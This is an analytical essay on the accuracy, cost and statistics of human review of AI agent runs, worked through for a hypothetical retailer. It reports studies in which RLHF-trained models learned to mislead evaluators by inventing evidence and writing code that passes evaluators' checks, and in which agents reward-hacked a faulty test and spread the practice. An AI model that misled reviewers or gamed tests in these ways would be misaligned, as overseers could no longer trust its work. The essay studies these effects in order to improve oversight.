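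It is worth asking reviewers why a run failed as well as where. In one *SearchAuditor* experiment, the researchers restarted failed runs from the step their system had identified as critical. The agent Kimi-K2.6 corrected 17% of its failures when given specific advice on what to change, but only 6% when given a general instruction to reconsider. It corrected 9% by starting again from scratch.

Overall verdicts are noisy too, as the maintainers' rejection of already accepted human patches suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people gave identical content ratings across the entire scale in the PRISM dataset. According to the paper, this may be because people have no real preference about routine material, such as a standard greeting, but still have to enter a number. It suggests measuring test-retest reliability by asking for the same judgement twice. If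 the retailer's reviewers often reverse their verdicts on runs they judged a month earlier, either the criteria are unclear or the runs are borderline cases that can teach the agent little.

### Faults behind a finished result

The faults that a reviewer misses are harder to learn about than disagreement, because nobody records them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured them by planting defects in code. Each of the 36 participants had six short programming tasks and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the study's automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%.

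One task was close to the retailer's business. The code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
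|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Almost everyone did some checking, and the biggest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. Giving reviewers specific questions, such as whether the amount in the payment record matches the price on the order, may help more than telling them to be careful, which would probably make little difference.

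The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The retailer therefore couldn't find its bad reviews by rechecking only the ones reviewers felt unsure about. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

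Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. If this holds for customer service, the retailer should recruit people who know refunds well and give little weight to whether they have used agents before.

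A second reviewer will catch some of what the first one misses, but usually less than it would if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. Detection in this study ranged from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the easiest. Suppose half of the retailer's faults were as hard to spot as those in the hardest task and half were as easy as those in the easiest. One reviewer would catch about 42% of them. Two reviewers would catch 15% of the hard faults and 94% of the easy ones, for an average of 55%. This is lower than the 66% they would catch if their misses were unrelated, because both would tend to miss the same hard faults.

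Adjudication doesn't solve this, because there is no disagreement to settle when both reviewers approve a bad run. For the hard faults, the retailer would do better to give one reviewer a different tool or more evidence, such as a direct comparison of orders and payments. Second readings are most useful when the verdict will have a large effect, for instance when it will be used to test an automated judge.

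### Rare faults and tired reviewers

Reviewers at the retailer are also at a disadvantage because they see faults less often than the people in the laboratory did. Four of the six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began with faulty code, two with silent defects and two with faults that the checks caught. At 20 minutes a run, a full-time reviewer at the retailer reads 120 runs a week. If 2% are unacceptable, that is two or three runs a week, and the reviewer may read only acceptable ones for days at a time.

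One result in the study may show how this affects attention. When a silent defect came immediately after a failure that the checks had caught, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If alertness does fade that fast, it would be worrying for the retailer's reviewers, who would typically read about 50 good runs between bad ones.

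In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising automation wears down the abilities needed to supervise it. They draw on research in automation, medicine and human-computer interaction. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. People who supervise a system that rarely fails lose track of what it is doing, and those who no longer do the work themselves gradually lose the skill to judge it. The studies they cite include one on boredom in operators of unmanned vehicles and another on doctors who may have lost skill after using AI in colonoscopies.

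*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar decline "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before any particular failure gets through. A manager who sees only approvals can't tell whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

How far this applies to sampled review is uncertain. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work in this field is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Mitchell and colleagues are also mainly concerned with users who supervise an agent while it works. Someone reviewing a finished run is under less pressure because they can take a break without delaying anything, but they still see a long series of acceptable runs and still lose practice.

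The paper recommends breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, including regular periods of doing the work without AI. The retailer could have each reviewer spend a day a week handling refund cases directly, which would interrupt the reading and keep their knowledge of the policy fresh. The paper also advises against productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A reviewer who has to finish 30 runs a day can meet the target most easily by approving them. These precautions are reasonable, but the paper doesn't test how many more faults they would help people reviewing agent runs to catch.

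### Planting faults to measure the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. They cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of threatening objects into X-rays of ordinary luggage. If reviewers start to miss planted errors, the company can give them a break, a different task or more training.

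This remedy makes it possible to measure reviewers' accuracy. Suppose the retailer gives each of its eight reviewers six planted bad runs a week, which adds 5% to their reading. After a month they have judged about 200, and if they caught 120, their catch rate is 60%. The retailer can also plant known good runs, as METR did with the human patches, to measure how often reviewers reject acceptable work. Suppose they reject 3% of it.

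Both kinds of error affect the measured failure rate. In a random sample of 1,000 runs with 20 bad ones, these reviewers would catch 12 and miss 8. They would also reject about 29 of the 980 good runs. The total of 41 rejections suggests a failure rate of 4.1%, about twice the true one, even though the reviewers missed two fifths of the real failures. With both error rates known, the retailer can correct the estimate:

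true failure rate = (share rejected − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0414 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), which gives 2%. The correction is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If reviewers wrongly rejected 2% of good runs but the retailer believed the figure was 3%, the formula would give about 0.3% instead of 2%. So when failures are rare, the retailer needs many known good runs as well as planted faults.

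If the planted faults are more obvious than real ones, the reviewers will look better than they are, and if they are all of familiar kinds, the exercise won't measure how well reviewers spot new ones. The best cases to plant are probably real failures found in some other way, such as through a confirmed customer complaint. The retailer should also leave planted runs out of the sample it uses to estimate the failure rate, and out of the agent's training data.

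Regularly planting faults may help keep reviewers alert, since they see bad runs more often. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge individual performance. Reviewers who expect that may learn to recognise the planted runs and pay less attention to everything else. It would be safer to use the results to assess the team as a whole, and to tell reviewers that some faults are planted.

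### Agents trained to convince

The faults described so far don't depend on what reviewers are likely to notice. Training on human judgements could change that, because it rewards whatever people approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models, one that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another that wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

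After the models were trained with reinforcement learning, evaluators approved more of their work, but the work was hardly more accurate. Evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval rate rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models had learned to quote selectively or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were hard to read.

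Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticised the story experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw only the opening, and in almost nine cases out of ten that wasn't enough to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the obvious way to earn reward was to sound correct. When they supplied the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose to about 70%, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell.

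In a further test they cut the story text again, as in the original experiment, but kept the newer model and new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the decline didn't return, so the original result seems to depend on the model or prompts. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. The original team replied that they had cut the story deliberately, to represent people who don't have time to check a long text.

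That defence is a reasonable description of some review, but it limits what we can learn from the experiment. The result seems most relevant where reviewers can't see the facts they are judging, for example if the retailer's reviewers read the conversation without the payment record.

The programming experiment is closer to ordinary review. Wen and colleagues noticed that their evaluators typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. The model then learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators came up with. The critics suspect that technical limits distorted this experiment too, since the training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and allowed only short programs, but they didn't rerun it. The experiment is still reason enough for reviewers to vary what they check. If everyone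 at the retailer checks the refund amount and nobody checks the delivery date, training will do more to correct errors in the refund amount than errors involving the delivery date.

Fatigue could make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent, confident summaries, training treats those approvals as successes, and the agent produces more summaries that are easy to skim. Nobody has yet shown this in a deployed agent. The company could check for it by measuring whether reviewers miss more planted faults after each round of training. If the catch rate falls with similar reviewers and planted faults, fatigue is one explanation. If it falls only when the planted faults come from the newest agent's runs, the agent's style is a more likely cause.

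### Pointing reviewers to suspect passages

Reviewers of very long runs need help finding the parts that matter. In *SearchAuditor*, a language model proposed trouble spots, and the four annotators confirmed, corrected or discarded them. This made it practical to annotate 1,243 runs, but it may also have steered the annotators towards errors that the model could recognise. Each run had only one annotator, and the paper doesn't compare assisted annotators with unassisted ones, so we can't tell how often this happened.

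The model's suggestions will often be wrong. The best system in the paper picked the exact critical step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the acceptable span in 58.7%, so a reviewer who relied on it would start in the wrong place about two times out of five. The longer runs in *LongRCA Bench* were harder, and the best method Zhang and colleagues tested on the full set found the exact step in 24.1%. Both systems were also given the information that the run had failed. The retailer's screening tool would first have to detect whether a run had failed, and a reviewer could easily assume that nothing was wrong with a run that had no highlighted passages.

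Reviewers can get help with the reading and still make the judgement themselves. The students who annotated *LongRCA Bench* had summaries of each part of the run, written by a language model that gave no opinion about the cause. Summaries help people navigate a long record but can leave out the crucial detail, so the students had to base their answers on the original text. Alternatively, reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the model's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is given. Reviewers then have to read the full record, which takes up most of the time that the pointers would save.

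As a compromise, the retailer can show the model's highlights on most runs and hide them on a random tenth. If reviewers find kinds of fault in the runs without highlights that they rarely find in the others, the highlights are narrowing their attention. The retailer can check this more directly by planting faults both inside and outside the highlighted passages. If reviewers catch, for example, 80% of the planted faults inside the highlights and 30% of those outside, they are mostly reviewing the model's suggestions, and the retailer should have them read more runs from beginning to end.

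The record may also leave out the agent's reasoning. *SearchAuditor* covers only models whose runs include their intermediate reasoning, which often shows why an agent chose a wrong answer. It leaves runs with hidden reasoning to future work. Reviewers of those runs have to rely more on the agent's tool calls and their results. In a refund case, they could see that the agent opened the order page and then refused the refund, but they might have to infer that it had misread the date.

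## What does a reviewer's time cost?

The retailer's $20 a review covers 20 minutes of one person's time at $60 an hour. It leaves out reviewer training, second opinions, and runs that prove unusable after somebody has read them. To budget properly, a team needs to know the cost of each usable judgement, meaning a verdict it can train on or count.

### From one reading to a usable judgement

cost per usable judgement = (n × t × w × (1 + q) + e × S) / (1 − d)

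Here n is the number of reviewers per run, t is the hours each reviewer spends on it, and w is the cost of an hour, including the employer's overheads or a vendor's margin. Training and quality checks add a fraction q to the reading time. A share e of the runs go to adjudication, which costs S per run. The team discards a share d of the runs after paying for the reading, perhaps because the record is incomplete or the customer's request was ambiguous.

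We can take e and d from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests automated judges of agents that operate computers and phones. Three people independently labelled each of 1,128 runs. All three agreed on 75%, and two senior reviewers settled the rest together. The team discarded 109 runs, about 10%, for quality problems.

Suppose the retailer sees the same rates with three reviewers, and two senior reviewers, paid $90 an hour, each spend 20 minutes on a disputed run. Training and quality checks add 10% to the reading, and half of that is for planted runs. With one reviewer there are no disagreements to settle, and the retailer discards only 5% of runs.

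| | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | $20 | $60 |
| Training and quality checks | $2 | $6 |
| Adjudication, averaged over all runs | none | $15 |
| Spent per run read | $22 | $81 |
| Runs discarded | 5% | 10% |
| Cost per usable judgement | $23 | $90 |
| Usable judgements for $20,000 | about 860 | about 220 |

A judgement from three reviewers costs almost four times as much as a judgement from one. This comparison slightly understates the cost of a single reviewer, because nobody else can disagree about an ambiguous run, so the run stays in the sample with whatever verdict that reviewer gave.

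Two reviewers may be a good compromise. Pairs of annotators in *OSReward* agreed on 83% of runs, so two reviewers would send about 17% to adjudication, compared with 25% for three. By the same formula, with 10% of runs discarded, each usable judgement would cost $60. That is two thirds of the price with three reviewers, but the retailer would find only about two thirds as many disputed runs.

Measuring agreement on only a small batch is cheaper still. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators label the same 15 runs, found that they agreed well, and gave each remaining run to one person, with a senior annotator checking some of the work. This seems sensible for training data, where occasional mistakes matter less than the number of labels. $90 a run is easier to justify for a test set that the retailer will use for a year to check its automated judge.

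The fraction q is easy to underestimate. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark for automated judges, people recorded themselves doing long computer tasks and reviewers checked the recordings. The work was originally estimated at 1,960 hours but took about 6,080, because calibrating the reviewers led to extra rounds of review. The share discarded can also be much higher than 10%. The team dropped 327 of the 850 examples meant to show a successful task, because it couldn't resolve the reviewers' concerns about them.

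### How long people take to read a run

The quickest reviews of agent runs covered here, in *Beyond Final Answers*, took 8 to 12 minutes each. Reviewers read the task, checked each step and recorded the type and location of any fabricated claim, with a reason. They then compared their answer with a model's.

Pisupati and colleagues' annotators took longer, about 20 minutes for a simulated retail customer-service run and 30 for a data-science coding run, although they didn't have to search for errors. AI judges had already flagged possible errors, and the annotators decided whether each flag was right, with the whole run available for context. A full review would probably take longer, so the retailer's 20 minutes may be too low if reviewers have to find every error themselves.

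In two other projects, reviewers had to find and explain errors. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts each examined 289 runs by teams of agents. For *TRAIL* (2025), an annotator labelled the errors in each run step by step, and machine learning researchers then checked the labels in four more rounds.

| Project | What people reviewed | One person's reading | All human review time per run |
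|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 experiments with games and robots | Two clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds |
| *Beyond Final Answers* | Industrial runs | 8 to 12 minutes | 8 to 12 minutes |
| *OSReward* | Computer and phone runs of up to 100 steps | 14 minutes at most, on average | 47 minutes per usable run |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Flagged errors in customer-service runs | 20 minutes | 20 minutes for most runs |
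| Pisupati and colleagues | Flagged errors in data-science runs | 30 minutes | 30 minutes for most runs |
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution* | Runs averaging 8 steps | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution* | Runs averaging 33 steps | 31 minutes | 93 minutes |
| *TRAIL* | General-assistant runs | 30 minutes | 110 minutes |
| *TRAIL* | Coding runs | 40 minutes | 120 minutes |
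| Lù and colleagues | Recordings with a median of 121 steps | 102 minutes | 189 minutes |

The *OSReward* figures are averages calculated from the project's total of roughly 800 hours, which includes adjudication and a second check of the hardest cases. Lù and colleagues' figures come from the vendor that did the work and are for recordings of people rather than agents.

A 20-minute review takes about 300 times as long as a comparison did in 2017. At $60 an hour, a four-second comparison costs 7 cents. Much of the difference is due to length, since a person can take in a two-second clip at a glance, but a refund case may depend on a date at step 4 and a payment at step 27. The 2017 comparisons also required almost no background, whereas the retailer's reviewers have to know the returns policy and be able to read a payment record. Reviewers on many projects now also have to say where a run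 went wrong and why, instead of only choosing the better clip.

Reading time grows more slowly than run length. The experts in *Rethinking Failure Attribution* spent 14 minutes on 8-step runs and 31 minutes on runs four times as long. A straight line through those two points gives a fixed 8 or 9 minutes to understand the task, plus about 40 seconds a step. By this estimate, a 30-step refund case would take 29 minutes and a 121-step recording about 90, close to the 102 minutes of Lù and colleagues' first review. The estimate is crude, and the *OSReward* annotators were much quicker on runs of up to 100 steps. They gave a verdict and tagged the kinds of error in failed runs, but didn't have to identify the step at fault, which may explain some of their speed.

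Checking annotations can take longer than making them. The four rounds of checking in *TRAIL* took 80 minutes a run, at least twice as long as the annotation. In the 63 runs the paper gives figures for, the checkers changed about 62 of 1,141 labelled steps. If every round covered all those runs, the team spent about 80 minutes of checking per change. That could be reasonable for a public benchmark, but for training data the retailer would do better to spend the time on new runs.

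### What an hour costs

Pay varies even more than reading time. Annotators for *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, earned 50 yuan an hour, or about $7. They had roughly a year's experience of labelling data for AI and at least an associate degree. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A 20-minute review would cost just over $2 at the annotators' rate and about $133 at the attorneys' rate.

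Rates also differ widely within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised pay from the public job boards of AI training platforms. On 4 December 2026, the median rate for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents was $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another. Advertised rates may not match what people earn, and the category combines very different jobs. Still, a buyer can't assume a standard price for an expert.

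This affects published estimates of labelling costs. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting abnormal behaviour in teams of agents, estimates the cost of human labelling for *TRAIL* at $38 a run. This estimate assumes $20 an hour, which seems low for machine learning researchers. At the retailer's rate of $60 an hour, the same work would cost $115.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by the AI researcher Lambert, puts the market price of preference labels at about $1 or more per label in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. That price is for comparing a model's responses to a prompt, which are usually much shorter than agent runs. The retailer would have to pay about $46 for someone to read and compare two of its agent's runs.

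Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It would buy 50,000 labels at $10 each, but only about 11,000 of the retailer's pairs. In Lambert's example, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches while the two sides work out what they want. Buyers often have to book work in fields such as coding weeks ahead, so they can't easily postpone it if the model isn't ready. According to Lambert, some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a final model. A buyer that uses only half of its labels pays twice as much for each label it uses.

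Developers' total spending is harder to establish, since Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the process. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites *TIME* magazine as reporting that each major developer spends roughly $1 billion a year. Lu writes for a recruitment company, which has an interest in making the market look large. The same article cites an estimate of $3.77 billion for the whole data collection and labelling market in 2024, which four developers spending $1 billion each would exceed. The figures cover different years and perhaps different kinds of work, so they could both be right, but we should treat the $1 billion as an order of magnitude. It also covers all kinds of human data, including example answers, so reviews of agent runs account for only part of it.

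### Working conditions and turnover

Many reviewers work on short contracts. 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who took work through the platform Mercor after AI had automated much of her field. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software, and nobody told her which company the work was for. She joined several hundred people writing chatbot questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and managers later cancelled it.

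Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and she had 45 minutes to join an introductory call. The job was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users. Because the first project had disappeared so suddenly, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. This is one person's account and it doesn't measure the quality of her ratings, but such conditions could lead to the tired, hurried reviewing that buyers want to avoid. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that some people in this workforce have full-time jobs and do this work in their off hours, so some reviewers may be tired before they start.

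Turnover also has a direct cost. Suppose the retailer spends $4,800 training each reviewer for two weeks. A reviewer who then works 2,000 hours completes about 6,000 reviews, and the training adds 80 cents to each. If the reviewer leaves after a month, the training adds $10 to each of about 480 reviews, half as much again as the reading itself. So steady employment can be cheaper than it looks, even at a higher wage. Some learning also comes only from practice on the task. Before the main work began, Zhang and colleagues had their annotators practise on 100 runs, which they used to refine how people searched a run and recorded evidence.

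### Costs that many runs can share

A reviewer's verdict applies to only one run, and a useful reward model may need thousands of verdicts, whereas the work of repairing a test or rubric is spread over every run it scores.

Suppose senior staff at the retailer spend 20 hours, at $90 an hour, fixing the refund criterion that gave 500 runs a week the wrong score. Over ten weeks, the $1,800 fix corrects 5,000 scores, at 36 cents each. The fix brings no further benefit once the returns policy changes or the agent stops making that mistake.

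According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write thorough standards for what counts as good work in their fields, so they seem to find this kind of work worth buying. More general criteria spread the cost over more cases. Lambert notes that developers generally create a separate rubric for each prompt, which becomes expensive over a large training set. To save money, they often start with a general rubric for a whole field and have a language model work out the detailed scores for each prompt. One refund rubric could cover most of the retailer's cases, while a firm whose agent does a different kind of research for every client would need far more criteria.

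A person can also write the correct answer to a task once and reuse it for every run. *MAADBench* lists a labelling cost of about zero because a program generates the escape-room puzzles its agents solve and can check every step. Someone still has to design the puzzles and the checks, and live customer cases don't come with a generated answer. The retailer could use this approach for simulated cases, where it sets the correct refund in advance, and save its reviewers for live ones.

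### What changes as agents improve

Agents that can handle longer tasks produce longer runs, which take more time to read. Failed runs add to the reading time, since those in *OSReward* were markedly longer than the successful ones. If the agent takes over work that used to need a lawyer, its reviewers may have to be lawyers too. Twenty minutes of a $400-an-hour lawyer's time would cost more than six of the retailer's reviews.

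Finding a failure also costs more when failures are rarer. If 2% of the retailer's runs are unacceptable and reviewers catch 60% of the bad runs they see, they must read about 83 random runs to catch one, at a cost of about $1,900. If the failure rate falls to 0.5%, the cost rises to about $7,700 at the same pay and reading speed. The lower failure rate may justify a smaller reviewing team, unless the remaining failures are the most harmful ones.

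Better tools can reduce the cost of review. Agent logs come in many formats, and *Annotrace* (2026) describes a workbench that converts them into one nested layout in which people can label individual steps. Teams write their own questions and labels, and a language model can answer the questions before the human annotator does. For *OSReward*, software removed runs spoiled by network failures or frozen programs before anyone read them. The retailer could likewise remove runs that failed because the payment system was down, so that it doesn't pay reviewers to read them.

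Having a language model draft labels may save reviewers less time than it seems to. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, had almost 1,800 runs with more than 63,000 steps. The researchers judged that labelling them by hand alone would be too expensive, so a model drafted the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then read each failed run in full, checked the evidence and decided every label. The draft therefore saved them some searching and writing but no reading. Their agreement was high, though anchoring on the shared draft may have contributed.

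The retailer could test this by giving drafts to half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' speed and how many planted faults they catch. If drafts cut a review from 20 minutes to 15, the retailer would save about $5,000 a week on 1,000 runs. The cost per caught fault would also fall if reviewers with drafts caught more than 45% of faults, compared with 60% without drafts.

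## How much can a small sample reveal about everything the agent did?

For $20,000 a week, the retailer can review 1,000 random runs and estimate the agent's failure rate to within about one percentage point. That estimate would be almost as precise if the agent handled ten million cases a week instead of 100,000, because precision depends mainly on how many runs people review and very little on their share of the total.

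### Why the number matters more than the share

If 2% of runs are unacceptable, a random run has a 2% chance of being bad whether it comes from a pool of 100,000 or ten million. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 bad runs, but luck can push the count up or down. The standard error measures the typical effect of that luck on the estimated rate:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the estimated failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of reviews. For 1,000 reviews and a 2% failure rate, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

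The formula omits the total number of runs, which matters only when reviewers read a large share of them. The standard error is then multiplied by √(1 − share reviewed), because fewer runs remain unknown. With 1,000 reviews, the margin is 0.82 points for an agent with 10,000 runs, 0.86 points for 100,000 and 0.87 points for ten million. A smaller retailer with 10,000 cases a week would need about 920 reviews to match the large retailer's precision, so it would pay about nine times as much per case.

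Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. The simple interval is unreliable when failures are few. If reviewers find 2 bad runs in 100, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and a negative rate is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for samples smaller than a few hundred. The Wilson interval is a better choice because it includes only the rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. For 2 bad runs in 100, it gives 0.6% to 7.0%. For 20 in 1,000, it gives 1.3% to 3.1%, or 1,300 to 3,100 bad runs in a week of 100,000.

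These intervals assume that every verdict is correct. If the retailer's reviewers catch 60% of bad runs and wrongly reject 3% of good ones, the retailer can correct for both errors, but the correction also magnifies the sampling error. The margin grows from 0.87 to about 2.2 percentage points, even if the retailer knows both error rates exactly. A thousand such verdicts give about the same precision as 160 perfect ones, so making reviewers more accurate may improve the estimate more than reviewing more runs would.

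### When reviewers find no failures

Suppose reviewers read 300 random runs and find nothing wrong. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is unlikely but not absurd, so a rate of 1% is still just about plausible. For any number of reviews, the highest plausible rate is the one that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/n when n is above about 30, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean reviews, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which allows up to 1,000 bad cases a week. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to 1.5%.

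Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial has no cases of a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups of patients, such as an age group. If 2% of the retailer's cases are large refunds, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. Even if all six reviews are clean, the agent could be mishandling up to 39% of large refunds. This figure comes from the full equation because six reviews are too few for the shortcut.

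A sample with no failures is also a poor way to check whether training has helped. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model to avoid a security flaw in code that compares secret tokens. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and the retrained model typically produced no failures, so the test couldn't distinguish them. It took a few hundred thousand attempts in total to confirm that the training had made the flaw rarer.

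### How many reviews it takes to see a rare fault

The same reasoning gives the chance of finding a fault. One random review misses a fault of frequency p with probability 1 − p, and n reviews all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Frequency of the fault | Cases a week | Chance of a sighting in 1,000 reviews | Reviews for a 95% chance | Hours of reading |
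|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 300 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 63% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1% | 300,000 | 100,000 |

For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the retailer would need about 30,000 reviews, which would take 10,000 hours and cost $600,000. At 1,000 reviews a week, the reviews would take 30 weeks, and the fault would affect about 300 customers in that time. If reviewers recognise the fault only 60% of the time, the retailer would need about 50,000 reviews.

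One sighting may not be enough, because a single odd run can look like an accident. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they wanted a 95% chance of missing none of up to ten new kinds. Under these conditions, the search could rule out only kinds that occurred more often than about once in 35,000 responses. If they had needed only a 95% chance of seeing a given fault once, the same sample would have been enough for a fault seven times rarer.

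### Reviewing some cases more often than others

The retailer may care more about large refunds than about other cases. Suppose 2,000 of the week's 100,000 cases are large refunds. Reviewers read 500 of these and find 25 failures, then read 500 of the other 98,000 cases and find 5.

Dividing 30 failures by 1,000 reviews gives a failure rate of 3%, which is far too high, because large refunds make up half of the sample but only 2% of the cases. The retailer has to weight each group by its share of all cases:

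failure rate = (0.02 × 5%) + (0.98 × 1%) = 1.08%

The retailer can get the same answer by weighting each failure by the number of cases it represents. Reviewers read a quarter of the large refunds, so each failure among them represents 4 cases. They read 1 in 196 of the others, so each failure there represents 196. The estimate is 25 × 4 + 5 × 196, or 1,080 bad cases. This works for any sampling plan that gives every run a known, nonzero chance of selection. If reviewers never read cases under $10, for instance, no weighting can recover the failure rate for those cases.

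Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate can still be imprecise. One more failure among the ordinary cases would raise the overall estimate by 0.2 percentage points. The table compares three ways of dividing 1,000 reviews, assuming true failure rates of 5% for large refunds and 1% for ordinary cases.

| Large refunds reviewed | Other cases reviewed | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for large refunds |
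|---|---|---|---|
| about 20 (a plain random sample) | about 980 | ±0.64 points | roughly ±10 points |
| 200 | 800 | ±0.68 points | ±2.9 points |
| 500 | 500 | ±0.86 points | ±1.7 points |

The middle option looks best for most purposes. It barely reduces overall precision, and it shows fairly well how the agent handles large refunds. An even split makes sense only if large refunds are the retailer's main concern.

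Unequal sampling can greatly improve the overall estimate when one small group accounts for most of the failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, where they varied the names and numbers in simple mathematics problems. In three examples, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures. In one of these, a problem about juggling balls, that value was the fraction 2/7.

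Kim and colleagues ran a small first batch, shifted the sampling towards input values that had caused failures, and repeated this several times. They also kept some sampling from the original mix so that no single result would get an enormous weight. In the best case, this matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer model runs. They knew every possible input and could check every answer automatically, so the retailer shouldn't expect a gain that large. It could still group cases by payment method, order age or an automated judge's score, and review more from the groups where failures turn up.

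### Failures that come in clusters

Agents that share notes, tools or code can fail together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built 12 networks of 256 agents and gave them a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade cheating. Each agent saw what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

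Suppose the retailer's agents work in teams that share notes, and reviewers read ten runs from each of 100 teams. If one run shows an agent copying a bad shortcut, the other nine probably do too, so reading them adds little. The standard adjustment is:

effective number of reviews = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs read per team, and ρ measures how alike runs from the same team are. If ρ is 0, the 1,000 reviews are as informative as 1,000 independent ones. If ρ is 1, a team's runs all succeed or all fail, and the reviews are only as informative as 100 independent ones. With a modest ρ of 0.2, they are as informative as about 360, and the margin of error for a 2% failure rate grows from 0.87 to 1.45 percentage points.

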